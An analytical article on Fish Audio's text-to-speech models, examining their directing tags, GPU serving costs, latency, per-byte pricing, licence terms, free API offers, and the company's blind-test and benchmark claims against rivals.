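Users direct S2 with the same kind of bracketed notes, which the company calls tags. In its guide, Fish Audio advises placing a tag right before the words it should affect. It also recommends combining an emotion with a physical reaction, as in [sigh] [sad], because the sigh makes the sadness more convincing.

Users have less control over where a tag's effect ends. According to Comfy, whose software lets users connect AI models into workflows, a tag applies until the next tag or the end of the sentence. But Fish Audio's guide warns that a [whispering] tag at the start of a two-sentence passage will make S2 whisper both sentences. The two accounts could differ because S2 has no fixed rule and has only learned a tendency from its training examples.

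According to the guide, some voices respond to a tag more than others, and users can reinforce a weak tag through the surrounding text. The reference clip is a likely cause of the difference, since a calm clip may outweigh a one-word tag such as [shouting].

In the funding post, Cao put the number of "natural language controls" at more than 15,000, but the post doesn't define the figure. Users can write any phrase they like, so it can't be the length of a fixed list. It may be a count of distinct tags in the training data or in customers' scripts.

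Lists of specific tags are much shorter. The release history lists more than 64 emotional expressions for S1, which took its directions in round brackets. The guide to S2 describes 27 tags as well tested, and in October 2026 Fish Audio offered 22 in the text box on its home page. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released a competing model called Seed TTS 3.0 on 1 December 2026. It has more than 80 emotion tags, also written in square brackets, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI配音也会“察言观色”了* (2026), a Chinese news article. Comparing that figure with 15,000 would be misleading, because it counts tags that the model officially supports.

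The number of tags that work reliably matters more to users than the total of 15,000. In its guide to S2.1 Pro, Runware calls free-form tags more expressive but less predictable than the core set, and recommends a simpler phrase when results vary between attempts. [whispers] is therefore a safer choice than [whispers sweetly], which may take several tries.

### What Drama 3 added

Fish Audio (2026) launched Drama 3 on 13 October with a headline promising direction in plain language, control of every word and changes of emotion mid-sentence. S2 could already change emotion mid-sentence, because it accepted free-form tags at any position and a writer could add a second tag halfway through a line.

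The clearest addition is the paired tag, which marks the end of an effect as well as the start. Fish Audio's *Text to Speech*, a guide for developers, describes paired tags as a way to direct specific words. To have the actress whisper only one word, a writer can now put:

> `I read your <whisper>letter</whisper> last night.`

With S2, the writer would have to put [whispering] before "letter" and something like [normal voice] before "last", then hope that the model returned to the earlier tone. The paired version marks exactly which word to whisper, so the writer doesn't have to guess how much of the text a tag affects. This is useful when the stress on a single word changes the meaning.

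The other change is that users can specify tone, pacing and character for Drama 3 without a fixed set of tags, according to Fish Audio's release history. S2's tags were already free-form, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new ability. The company's guide to S2 mostly lists single reactions and moods, such as a gasp or an angry tone. Fish Audio presents Drama 3 as a model for creators who direct a performance line by line.

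Other companies have similar features. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* describes a model that accepts tags within the text and can change expression mid-sentence. Developers can also describe the scene and give each character a profile and notes on pace, tone and accent.

Among Fish Audio's models, paired tags are no longer limited to Drama 3. Cao writes that S3 Pro also accepts them, along with bracketed directions, so a business that uses S3 Pro for phone calls can still mark a word for emphasis.

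## What speech costs to produce and what Fish Audio charges

Every sentence Fish Audio generates takes time on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs large AI models. Most of the company's published speed figures come from the H200, an Nvidia GPU that it prices at about $30,000. The cost of a sentence depends mostly on how many others the chip can produce at once.

### Keeping the chip busy

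The chip has to read the larger network's 4 billion parameters from memory for each of the 43 time steps in "I read your letter last night". At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 8 gigabytes per step. The arithmetic for one voice takes far less time than the reading, so most of the chip is idle. Liao estimated in Fish Audio's *テキスト読み上げ API を無料にした方法* (2026), a Japanese engineering post, that a simply built TTS service can use less than 10% of a GPU when it handles one request at a time.

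The main remedy is batching. With 64 requests in a batch, each reading of the parameters moves all 64 sentences forward by one step. Fish Audio uses continuous batching, in which a new request joins as soon as another finishes. In a fixed batch, no new request could take the place of the actress's two-second line until the three-minute narration in the same batch was done.

Liao published measurements of S2.1 Pro on one H200. The third column below is the total divided by the number of requests.

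| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each | Median delay before the first data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 154 | 73 ms |
| 8 | 1,206 | 151 | 81 ms |
| 64 | 8,006 | 125 | 110 ms |
| 512 | 19,517 | 38 | 525 ms |

Going from 1 request to 64 multiplies output by 52 and adds only 37 milliseconds of delay, but going from 64 to 512 multiplies output by only 2.4 and delay by almost 5. The 52-fold figure, which the company often repeats, compares one system at two loads rather than a new system with an old one.

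Fish Audio also stores the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the amount of data to be read. Rounding can damage the sound, so engineers check each change against the 16-bit version. Both versions must produce identical tokens for the first five time steps of a fixed test. The check is needed because a bug during development once made the model repeat a single token while its speed looked normal. The test catches gross errors, but it covers less than a quarter of a second of speech, so Liao goes too far when he treats it as direct proof that rounding doesn't weaken a cloned voice.

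Another saving comes from the cache that lets the servers reuse their work on a reference clip. SGLang, the serving software that Fish Audio built its engine on, originally looked up stored prompts by their text tokens. Fish Audio's researchers extended the lookup to include audio tokens, presumably because text tokens alone might not distinguish two people reading the same words.

The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* puts the average hit rate of this cache at 86.4%, with peaks above 90%, but doesn't specify whether that is a share of requests or of prompt tokens. Either way, the saving applies to voices in steady use, such as a company's phone agent, and not to a new voice that a creator clones for one line.

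The last saving comes from running the decoder on the same chip while the engine generates tokens. Generating tokens mostly keeps the memory busy, so the decoder can use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. vLLM (2026), a project that makes rival serving software, describes the same mismatch in other speech models. The generator has to work one step at a time, while the decoder can process many steps in parallel, so a scheduler that treats them alike slows both. The decoder also receives its tokens in pieces, which must be large enough to give it the context to join them smoothly but small enough that the first sound doesn't arrive late.

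### Real-time factor

Real-time factor (RTF) is the time a system takes to generate speech, divided by the length of that speech. Fish Audio's researchers reported an RTF of 0.195 for S2 on one H200, so ten seconds of speech takes 1.95 seconds to generate, and the actress's line takes about 0.4 seconds. Live playback needs an RTF below 1. Above that, playback runs out of audio before the next piece is ready.

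The openly released version of S2 was slower than Fish Audio's own service. The SGLang team, which worked with Fish Audio on the release, measured an RTF of 0.340 for one request on the same type of chip, 0.676 for four at once and 1.097 for eight. With eight requests, ten seconds of speech took almost eleven seconds to generate. One cause was that the software ran the small network's nine predictions separately for each request instead of batching them. The team listed batching as a future improvement, so later versions may have closed some of the gap.

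### From 3,000 to 8,000 tokens a second

In March 2026, Fish Audio reported that one H200 could produce more than 3,000 "acoustic tokens" a second with S2. By July, the figure for S2.1 Pro was more than 8,000 tokens a second. S2 produces ten tokens for every time step, so the two figures are comparable only if they count tokens the same way.

Speech has about 21.5 time steps a second, so if a token in the July figures means one time step, a request's speed in tokens a second multiplied by its RTF should come to about 21.5. When it launched free access to S2.1 Pro, Fish Audio (2026) gave 125 tokens a second at an RTF of 0.17, for a product of 21.3. SGLang's 63.3 tokens a second at 0.340 give 21.5. In both cases, a token is therefore a time step, not an individual codebook entry.

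The March unit is less certain, because elsewhere in the technical report "acoustic tokens" means the nine finer tokens in each time step. It is almost certainly the same as the July unit, though, which makes the increase about 2.7 times. If the March figure counted the nine finer tokens, 3,000 tokens would be only 333 time steps a second, about three times S2's speed on a single request, and the July figure would be a 24-fold improvement. Fish Audio claimed only that throughput under heavy load had more than doubled.

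That may understate the progress. Fish Audio let the RTF rise to almost 0.5 when it measured the March maximum, while the July system was still at 0.17. With 512 requests, the July system reached 19,517 tokens a second at an RTF of about 0.56, slightly over the March limit. At equal speed per listener, the gain is therefore between 2.7 and 6.5 times. The model changed along with the engine, so some of the gain may not come from the serving software.

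At 8,006 tokens a second, one chip produces about 370 seconds of speech every second.

### How soon the sound starts

Time to first audio matters most in live calls, where a caller hears the delay as silence. Fish Audio has reported a lower figure with each model, but the figures don't all measure the same part of the process.

| Model | At the server | Over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | About 100 ms | — |
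| S2.1 Pro | About 70 ms | — |
| S3 Pro | About 40 ms (median) | 80 ms from the western United States |

The S2 figure comes from favourable conditions, with the reference clip already cached. SGLang measured an average of 173 milliseconds for the open release. Fish Audio also gave a figure of about 90 milliseconds for S2.1 Pro on its "standard API" but didn't say where it took the measurement, so that figure doesn't belong in either column.

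Live calls use a separate service that processes the prompt when the connection opens, and Liao notes that the delay figures leave out this step. Leaving it out is reasonable for an agent that stays connected throughout a call, but an app that opens a new connection for each sentence would wait longer than the figures indicate.

Cao compares S3 Pro's delay of 80 milliseconds with 235 to 275 for three models from Cartesia and ElevenLabs. S3 Pro is about three times as fast in this test, which Fish Audio ran from a single region. Half of S3 Pro's delay came from outside the inference service, so customers farther from Fish Audio's servers should expect longer delays. Fish Audio is not alone at this speed. In *Multimodal Inference at the Speed of Light*, Nari Labs advertises less than 50 milliseconds at the server for its fast version of Qwen3-TTS, an Alibaba model.

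### Paying by the byte

S3 Pro costs $15 per million UTF-8 bytes of text, the same as S1, S2 Pro and S2.1 Pro. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as numbers, uses one byte for an English letter, a space or a common punctuation mark, usually two for an accented letter and usually three for a Chinese character.

Fish Audio charges by the size of the input text, at $15 per million bytes. "I read your letter last night" has 29 characters including spaces, takes 29 bytes and costs about 0.04 cents. A Chinese version, 我昨晚读了你的信, has only 8 characters but takes 24 bytes, so it costs slightly less. A million Chinese characters cost $45, compared with $15 for a million English ones, but Chinese needs far fewer characters to say the same thing. Stage directions probably count as input too, in which case adding [whispering] and a space to the English line would raise its price by almost half.

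Fish Audio has also advertised the price as "$15 per million characters", which is right only for plain English text, where each character takes one byte. Google Cloud charges by the character for its older WaveNet and Standard voices, and its *Text-to-Speech pricing* counts a Japanese character as one, however many bytes it takes. A million three-byte Japanese characters would cost $16 with WaveNet and $45 with Fish Audio.

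The price of an hour of speech depends on the assumed reading speed. Fish Audio's *API Pricing* equates a million bytes with about 180,000 English words or 12 hours of speech, which works out at $1.25 an hour. But that is 250 words a minute, much faster than most narrators read. At 150 words a minute, the same text lasts 20 hours and costs 75 cents an hour. Zhou put the price at about 80 cents in his post on S1, which fits a normal reading pace better.

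Drama 3, Fish Audio's model for directed performance, has a launch price of $10 per million bytes through 14 December 2026. That is 80% below the list price, which must therefore be $50. Drama 3 is cheaper than the model for phone calls until the launch price ends, and will then cost more than three times as much.

The independent testing company behind Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* lists the prices of competing models per million characters. These are from August 2026.

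| Model | Price per million characters |
|---|---|
| Speechify Simba 3.2 | $10 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | $15 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $18.30 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | $49 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $50 |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | $100 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | $100 |

The list predates ElevenLabs v4 and Cartesia Sonic 3.6, the newer models that Cao compares with S3 Pro, so the gap may have changed. In September, Nari Labs priced its two versions of Qwen3-TTS at $5 and $10, though both were free during a public test. Fish Audio is therefore cheap compared with the best-known specialist companies, but it is not the cheapest provider.

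Fish Audio claims in an August post on X, *We Made Our Best Voice Model Free*, that S2.1 Pro cost about one-sixth as much as ElevenLabs' comparable service at launch. That roughly matches the price of Eleven v3, which costs 6.7 times as much as S2.1 Pro, but Flash v2.5, which ElevenLabs sells for quick responses, costs only 3.3 times as much. Fish Audio's *Cheapest Text to Speech API for Developers in 2026* also implies a smaller gap. It estimates that a customer with 20 million characters a month would save about $800 compared with ElevenLabs' Business plan. Fish Audio would charge $300 for that much English text, so ElevenLabs' price would be about $1,100, or less than four times as much.

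Customers can pay as they go or take a monthly plan, whose fee becomes credit toward usage. The plan now determines how many requests a customer can run at once. Until at least October, that limit depended on how much the customer had prepaid. According to Fish Audio's *Pricing & Rate Limits*, customers who had prepaid less than $100 could run 5 requests at once, and those who had prepaid $1,000 or more could run 50. If each reply on a support call takes four seconds, running 5 requests at once allows about 75 replies a minute.

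### Which weights are free, and for whom

Anyone can download the weights of the Fish Speech models S1-mini and S2 Pro. The S2 release also includes code for further training and a version of the serving engine. Later models are available only as a hosted service, so the best downloadable model dates from March. S2 Pro has had more than 436,000 downloads in a single month, though this figure doesn't show how many people or products use it.

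The company often calls these models open source, but S2's licence is much narrower than that term usually implies. Fish Audio allows free use for research, hobbies, evaluation and testing, but requires a separate written agreement for commercial use. Commercial use includes products, hosted services, a business's internal operations and anything that produces revenue, even indirectly. A company can try the model for free, for example, but would need a paid licence to narrate its staff training videos.

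The licence also forbids using the model or its output to create or improve any other foundational generative AI model, so a rival could not legally train its own speech model on audio generated with S2. Users otherwise own the audio they make. Anyone who passes the model on, or offers a product that contains it, must include the licence and display "Built with Fish Audio". Fish Audio can end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

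According to vLLM's guide, S2 Pro also uses about 48 gigabytes of GPU memory in the reference set-up, more than any ordinary gaming card has. Much of that memory is probably reserved for caching, since Fish Audio serves S2.1 Pro from 32-gigabyte cards.

Fish Audio's guide to cheap TTS suggests that self-hosting the model soon pays off above 50 million characters a month. That much English text costs $750 through the API. Running a GPU all month at $3 an hour costs about $2,190, so the break-even point would be closer to 150 million characters a month, before any licence fee. A smaller GPU would lower that figure.

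### The free API

Free access to the hosted service is a separate offer, and the company has extended it repeatedly.

| Date in 2026 | What Fish Audio offered |
|---|---|
| 23 June | S2.1 Pro free until 24 July, soon extended to the end of July |
| 27 July | Extended to the end of August |
| 27 August | Extended through November |
| 2 December | S3 Pro free under the name `s3-pro-free` |

Fish Audio wrote in its press release that S2.1 Pro would be free "through the end of August", and developers had already been using it without charge for five weeks. SiliconANGLE mistakenly reported in July that free access would start at the end of August.

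The free service has no fixed limit on characters, but Fish Audio can slow down or restrict heavy users under a fair-use policy. That is more generous than ElevenLabs' free plan, which Fish Audio estimates covers roughly 6 to 10 minutes of speech a month. But users of free S2.1 Pro got no guarantee of speed or availability, and Fish Audio could use their requests to improve its models. The company asked businesses with more than $1 million in annual recurring revenue to contact it before building on the free version.

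The free and paid versions have the same weights, so paying doesn't buy a better voice. According to The Next Web, the paid plans come with guarantees on delay and uptime. Fish Audio's *Choosing a Model* recommends paid S2.1 Pro to customers who need a guaranteed time to first audio and a "DPA", probably a data processing agreement, which governs how a supplier handles personal data.

The guarantees are harder for ordinary customers to get with S3 Pro. Cao writes that commitments on delay, data processing and zero data retention are available under an enterprise agreement, so paying $15 per million bytes doesn't appear to be enough to get them. The clearest benefit of paying as you go is the low-latency setting, which the free version lacks. On its price page, Fish Audio now recommends `s3-pro-free` for testing, prototyping and development. Its earlier advice on free S2.1 Pro also included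 "smaller businesses".

### Whether lower costs explain the free offer

In the funding post for Fish Audio, Cao wrote that a rebuilt serving system had cut the cost per request so far that "giving the model away became a successful strategy". Liao wrote that work that once needed four H200s now runs on one, and that free access reflects this structural saving rather than a subsidy.

A rough calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose an H200 costs $3 an hour to run, including power and housing. The purchase price alone, spread over four years, is about 86 cents an hour.

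| Load on one H200 | Hours of speech produced per hour | Cost of an hour of speech |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, July | 7 | 42 cents |
| Heavy load, March | 139 | 2.2 cents |
| 64 requests, July | 372 | 0.8 cents |

Fish Audio charges about 80 cents for an hour of speech. A service that handled one request at a time would spend half that price on the chip, which would make free access expensive. Full batches reduce the chip cost to almost nothing. The March engine already had continuous batching, and the improvements since then have saved less than 1.5 cents per hour of speech, so on these numbers Fish Audio could have afforded free access before the rebuild.

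Real demand rises and falls, so chips sit idle at quiet times. Because the company has to own enough chips for the busiest hour, a faster engine saves more than it would if demand were steady. According to Liao, GPU use in a cluster that only serves requests is about 50%, and the company raised it to more than 90%. By his own description, low-priority jobs that clean training data fill the idle time, so the increase doesn't support his conclusion that the same hardware can handle twice as many requests. Running those jobs in idle time saves money only if Fish Audio would otherwise have paid for other machines to do them. Liao doesn't break down the fourfold gain, so it is unclear how much of it comes from using idle time this way.

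It is also hard to tell how much of the speed comes from Fish Audio's own kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Fish Audio reports that they are 2.1 to 4.3 times faster than a standard alternative, but that result is for the version written for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The 8,006 tokens a second were measured on an H200, which uses a different version. The kernels' advantage over Nvidia's standard library also shrinks as batches grow, from 6.2 times for one request to 1.7 times for 64, so it is smallest when the system is busy, which matters most for cost.

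If all of Fish Audio's $21 million in annual recurring revenue came from speech at 80 cents an hour, customers would receive about 26 million hours a year. Eight H200s running constantly with 64 requests could produce that. Even if uneven demand meant the company needed ten times as many, that would be 80 GPUs, and it operates about 500 of several types. Free users could therefore generate as much speech as paying customers without using most of the company's GPUs.

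Low serving costs make the free offer affordable, but paying customers or investors still have to cover them. In return, Fish Audio gets training data and the chance that developers who start for free will later need higher limits or a contract. The repeated extensions of the offer suggest that the company considers this a good trade, although after raising $52 million it could also have afforded a promotion that lost money. Neither Cao nor Liao says how much speech free users generate or what share of them go on to pay.

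## How good the speech is

In its funding post, Fish Audio wrote that 66% of listeners preferred S2.1 Pro to leading competitors in blind tests, where listeners don't know which model made which recording. Its press release, *The voice AI platform grew from a side project to $21M ARR* (2026), gives the figure as "nearly 67%", which SiliconANGLE rounded to 67%. Neither company document describes the tests.

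The "nearly 67%" figure probably belongs to an older model, S2 Pro. Fish Audio's *We Blind-Tested Our TTS Against Every Major Competitor. Here Are the Results* (2026) reports a 65.7% win rate for S2 Pro in a test that ended on 5 April, eleven weeks before S2.1 Pro came out. Fish Audio's website also advertised a "66% win rate" for S2 Pro in April. "Nearly 67%" is an odd way to round 65.7%, so there may have been a second test on S2.1 Pro, but only the April test has a public design.

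### The company's blind test

Fish Audio's web studio gives users two versions of each piece of speech to choose from. For ten days, each version had a 10% chance of coming from a rival's model instead. Users saw the same text and page either way. The voices were the 500 most popular in the public library, and the company had already cloned them on the rivals' systems. A comparison counted only if the user played both versions at least twice and then downloaded exactly one, which became the winner.

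More than 71,000 pairs of recordings produced 5,098 valid comparisons. Fish Audio estimates that 70% of the users were new to the service. Downloads are a good measure because people were choosing audio they meant to use. But the 66% is a share of comparisons, not of listeners. The post doesn't give the number of listeners, and one user could have supplied dozens of comparisons. The company calculated its margins of error as if every comparison were independent, so they are too narrow if a few people made many of the choices.

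S2 Pro was compared with three ElevenLabs models (v3, Multilingual v2 and Flash v2.5), Inworld's TTS 1.5 Max, MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD and Fish Audio's own S1. Its 65.7% win rate covers all six, but most of the comparisons were with S1. The published sample counts add up to 10,196, twice the number of comparisons, because each comparison involves two models. The five outside models account for only 2,063 of that total. At least 3,035 comparisons, or 60%, were therefore between two Fish Audio models, although the post describes all 5,098 as "cross-provider".

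The headline figure thus mostly measures how often S2 Pro beat its predecessor. The results against individual rivals are more useful:

- 60% against ElevenLabs v3, in 581 comparisons
- 80% against Inworld, in 261
- 95% against MiniMax, in 142

Together these come to about 70%, so leaving S1 out would have given the company a better number to advertise. The MiniMax result is doubtful because Fish Audio suspected a fault in its own connection to MiniMax's service, couldn't find one, and stopped that part of the test early. The result against ElevenLabs v3 is the most informative, since v3 was the strongest rival in the test and could accept nearly all the texts. Its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, even if every comparison was independent.

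To rank the models, the company used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $p$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

S2 Pro's strength was 3.07, S1's was 1.86 and ElevenLabs v3's was 1.80. Based on these strengths, S1 should beat v3 only 51% of the time, but it won 64% of their 150 comparisons. S1's strength is based mainly on its many comparisons with S2 Pro, and the users who compared it with v3 may have had different texts or languages, which a single strength per model doesn't account for.

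Based on the scores, S2 Pro would beat v3 about 77% of the time in Chinese, compared with 62% in Japanese and in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Its lead in Japanese is much closer to its lead in English and Spanish than to its lead in Chinese, although Fish Audio describes the Japanese and Chinese leads as similar. The Chinese scores come from only 329 comparisons, including those between two Fish Audio models.

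Some features of the test favoured Fish Audio. The company acknowledges that returning users may have grown used to its sound. New users could have a weaker form of this bias, because they picked a voice from a library whose samples presumably came from Fish Audio's models. A rival's clone might lose simply because it sounded different from the sample.

Stage directions are another possible problem. Fish Audio put them in round brackets before sending them to v3, but ElevenLabs uses square brackets in its examples for the newer v4. If v3 also requires square brackets, it may have read some directions aloud or ignored them. The other two ElevenLabs models and Inworld received the text without directions, which should have made their task easier.

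### The Speech Arena

Fish Audio said it built its own test because it distrusted public leaderboards. Liao, who wrote the post, argued that the leaderboards use short, simple sentences and leave out long passages, dialogue and directions. He wrote that audio files on one leaderboard, TTS-Arena-V2, contained data that could reveal which company made them. He also accused companies of tuning models to the test sentences, submitting hand-picked versions and organising votes. He concluded that leaderboards had become "marketing tools".

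One of the leaderboards he named is Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena. Listeners hear two models read the same text and pick the more natural one. The votes produce an Elo score, a rating first developed for chess. For models with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with $R = 400\log_{10} p$ plus a constant. Only the gap between two ratings matters.

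At the start of August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked S2.1 Pro 14th of 92 models, with a score of 1,139. Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 1,229. By the end of the month S2.1 Pro had reached about 1,146, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fish Audio S2.1 Pro Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*. The gap of 83 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-83/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.62} \approx 0.62,$$

so the leader would win about 62% of votes against S2.1 Pro. With the earlier score of 1,139, the share is 63%. Listeners would still prefer S2.1 Pro in more than a third of comparisons with the best model on the board.

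The August ratings also cover all the models in the company's test, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly. The table shows the share of comparisons S2 Pro would be expected to win based on each set.

| Opponent | Fish Audio's test | Speech Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S1 | 62% | 58% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 63% | 43% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 69% | 54% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 75% | 56% |
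| Inworld TTS 1.5 Max | 84% | 40% |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 96% | 43% |

In both tests, S2 Pro did better than S1 and the two older ElevenLabs models, but it beat each of the three newest rivals in one test and lost to it in the other. The results differ most for Inworld and MiniMax, which came last in Fish Audio's test.

### How both results can hold

The choice of voices probably explains much of the difference. Speech Arena scores are based on each company's own stock voices, while Fish Audio's test used clones of voices from its library. A company with excellent stock voices but mediocre cloning would do well in Speech Arena and badly in Fish Audio's test. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a separate arena for cloned voices, in which every model copies the same eight professional English recordings. That arena is closer to Fish Audio's test, but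 its source recordings are much cleaner than those a public voice library is likely to contain.

The texts and listeners differ too. Studio users brought their own scripts, in many languages and often with stage directions. The Speech Arena's prompts cover customer service, entertainment, assistants and factual explanation, and some include strings of letters and digits. Most of its ratings come from a paid panel, and the panelists for the English arenas are native speakers living in the US or UK. A model that is strongest in Chinese and in acted dialogue would do better in the studio.

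The field had also changed by the time of the funding announcement. Eight of the nine highest-rated models in August came out in April or later, so hardly any of them could have been in the spring test. In the Speech Arena, a model needs a rating lead of about 115 points to win 66% of votes. S2.1 Pro had that lead over models rated around 1,024, which ranked roughly 65th. The claim that it won two-thirds of comparisons with "leading competitors" therefore doesn't describe how it compared with the leaders in July.

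Artificial Analysis's current rules address some of Liao's objections. It converts all clips to one format and volume, which should remove identifying data, and its paid raters never see model names. It also compares the paid panel's rankings with the public's, which makes organised voting easier to spot. But the rules don't specify how long the prompts are, so his complaint about short sentences may still be valid.

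The leader in the Speech Arena changes quickly. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Realtime TTS 1.5 Max first with a score of 1,208, and by August about seven models were within a few points of that score or above it. When ElevenLabs launched v4 in September, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) said in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that it ranked first and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. ElevenLabs and Fish Audio each do well in their own tests, so neither company's percentage is much use for comparing the two.

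On 2 December, Cao reported that S3 Pro was tied for first place overall in the Speech Arena, a leaderboard whose reliability Liao had questioned eight months earlier. A tie most likely means the margins of error overlap. In August, for example, the top two models were 2 points apart, with margins of 16 points each. If S3 Pro's rating is at least as high as the August leader's, listeners would choose it over S2.1 Pro about 62% of the time, a large improvement for one generation. S3 Pro also leads Artificial Analysis' test of difficult names and numbers.

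### Vapi's Humanness Index

Vapi, which sells software for building voice agents, runs a blind test closer to a phone call. Two models read the same customer support prompt in the same cloned voice, at phone quality, and listeners choose the one that sounds more human. Vapi's index sets real human speech at 100. On 31 July 2026, its page for Fish Audio listed S2.1 Pro first at 101, ahead of Simba 3.2 at 100 and ElevenLabs v3 at 97.

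That ranking was based on only 103 votes, so a win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Vapi put S2.1 Pro's likely rank anywhere from first to ninth. The score of 101 is therefore not evidence that the model sounds more human than people do.

Fish Audio also made the clips itself. It had four voices read 20 prompts each and sent the 80 recordings to Vapi, which checked them against the script and evened out the sound. Vapi says it accepts clips from a model's maker when its own system has no API access. But Vapi measured S2.1 Pro's delay over Fish Audio's live API, so it could evidently reach the service.

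Since the model's output varies, a company could generate each line ten times and send only the best take, and checking the clips against the script wouldn't reveal this. Nothing suggests that Fish Audio did this, but Vapi could rule it out by generating the clips itself.

### Word errors and voice similarity

Fish Audio's researchers also tested S2 automatically. To find its word error rate (WER), they had software transcribe the generated speech and compared the transcript with the original text:

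$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words in the text. One wrong word in "I read your letter last night" gives a WER of 1/6, or 16.7%.

On Seed-TTS-Eval, a common test of cloned speech, the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* gives S2 error rates of 0.99% in English, or about one wrong word in 100, and 0.54% in Chinese. These are the lowest in the report's comparison, though S1 had the same rate in Chinese. S2 improved only slightly on S1's 1.07% in English. On a harder set of Chinese sentences, the error rate fell much further, from 17.00% for S1 to 5.99% for S2, slightly above the 5.83% of CosyVoice 3, an open model.

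At error rates this low, some of the remaining errors probably come from the transcription software. WER also misses some mistakes that listeners would notice. If S2 pronounced "read" as "reed" in the actress's line, the software would still write "read", and the score would be perfect. Liao warned in the April post that pushing WER too low makes speech sound robotic and over-articulated. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded S2 for accurate transcripts, so its low WER partly reflects that training, although the test used different transcription software.

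This comparison includes both old and new rivals. Qwen3-TTS came out in 2026, but the Seed-TTS figures come from a 2024 paper. MiniMax's entry is Speech-02, from early 2025, although the company had released versions 2.6 and 2.8 by the time S2 came out. ElevenLabs and Google don't appear.

A second test set, from MiniMax, covers 24 languages. S2 had the lowest error rate in 11, ElevenLabs in 10 and MiniMax in 3. The table shows some of S2's best and worst results.

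| Language | Fish Audio S2 | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73% | 2.25% | 16.03% |
| English | 1.62% | 2.16% | 2.34% |
| German | 0.55% | 1.91% | 0.57% |
| Greek | 5.74% | 2.02% | 0.99% |
| Vietnamese | 7.41% | 0.88% | 73.42% |
| Romanian | 10.74% | 2.88% | 1.35% |
| Hindi | 14.64% | 6.96% | 5.83% |

S2 got about one word in seven wrong in Hindi and one in nine in Romanian, where its error rate was eight times that of ElevenLabs. Fish Audio's researchers say that rivals do better mainly in languages with less than 1,000 hours of training data, which is under 0.01% of S2's total. S1 was much worse, with error rates of 32% in Hindi and 78% in Vietnamese, so more data and training clearly helped. Quality still varies across the 80 languages that Fish Audio claims to support.

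The report doesn't specify which versions of the MiniMax and ElevenLabs models were tested. The test set comes from a May 2025 paper on MiniMax's speech model, and Fish Audio's researchers may have copied the rivals' scores from that paper. ElevenLabs' error rates of more than 70% in Thai and Vietnamese also suggest that its model was an old one that didn't support those languages. S2's 11 wins are therefore good evidence that it is accurate in major languages, but weak evidence that it was better than what ElevenLabs and MiniMax sold in 2026.

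A third test, CV3-Eval, covers nine languages and uses less tidy recordings. S2 had the lowest error rate in all nine, averaging 3.01%, compared with 3.96% for S1. The only outside models tested were versions of CosyVoice.

#### Likeness to the original speaker

To measure how well S2 clones a voice, the researchers used software that turns a recording into a vector describing the speaker. They compared the vector $u$ of the reference clip with the vector $v$ of the generated speech:

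$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

A higher score means the software rates the voices as more alike. S2 scored highest in 17 of the 24 languages, including Hindi, where it got the voice right more often than the words. In English it scored 0.797, against 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. These scores show that S2 captures features the software uses to tell speakers apart, but a friend of the actress may recognise her by different ones.

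In a small outside test of five languages, aufklarer reported strong similarity for German and Arabic (*Fish Audio S2 Pro rows in a multilingual voice-cloning benchmark*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face). This is consistent with the company's results, in which S2 beat both rivals on similarity in those two languages.

S2 does less well at keeping a voice steady over long passages. The researchers tested this by comparing the reference clip with overlapping three-second pieces of the output. S2 had the lowest word error rate, 4.38% in English, compared with 28% for VibeVoice, an open model from Microsoft. But VibeVoice sounded closer to the reference in both English and Chinese, and both VibeVoice and Qwen3-TTS varied less than S2 from piece to piece. The report describes S2 as stable over long passages, which fits its word accuracy better than its voice.

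### Tests with AI judges

These scores don't measure delivery. Human listeners can judge it, but they are slow and expensive, so Fish Audio's researchers also used AI models that take audio input to judge it.

S2's most prominent result is an overall win rate of 81.88% against OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts on EmergentTTS-Eval, a set of difficult texts that involve emotion, laughter, foreign words, questions and complicated sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the two models' readings of each text and picked a winner. Before the test, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite all of S2's texts, to show how well S2 follows detailed directions.

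Better prompts alone can raise the score considerably. With more detailed prompts, gpt-4o-mini-tts won 62% of comparisons against its own output from ordinary prompts. The report doesn't give a score for S2 on the original texts, so the effect of the rewriting on its score is unknown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.00% with ordinary prompts and 79.10% with detailed ones, so S2's lead over it was small even after the rewriting.

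S2's win rate also varied by category. It had the highest win rates for laughter and similar sounds (91.61%), questions and complicated sentences. On emotions it won 86.61%, while several Google and OpenAI models won more than 90%. Its word error rate was 8.15%, slightly higher than the OpenAI baseline's 7.23%. The report omits one of the benchmark's six categories, which tests difficult pronunciations such as web addresses and formulas. These are common in business calls.

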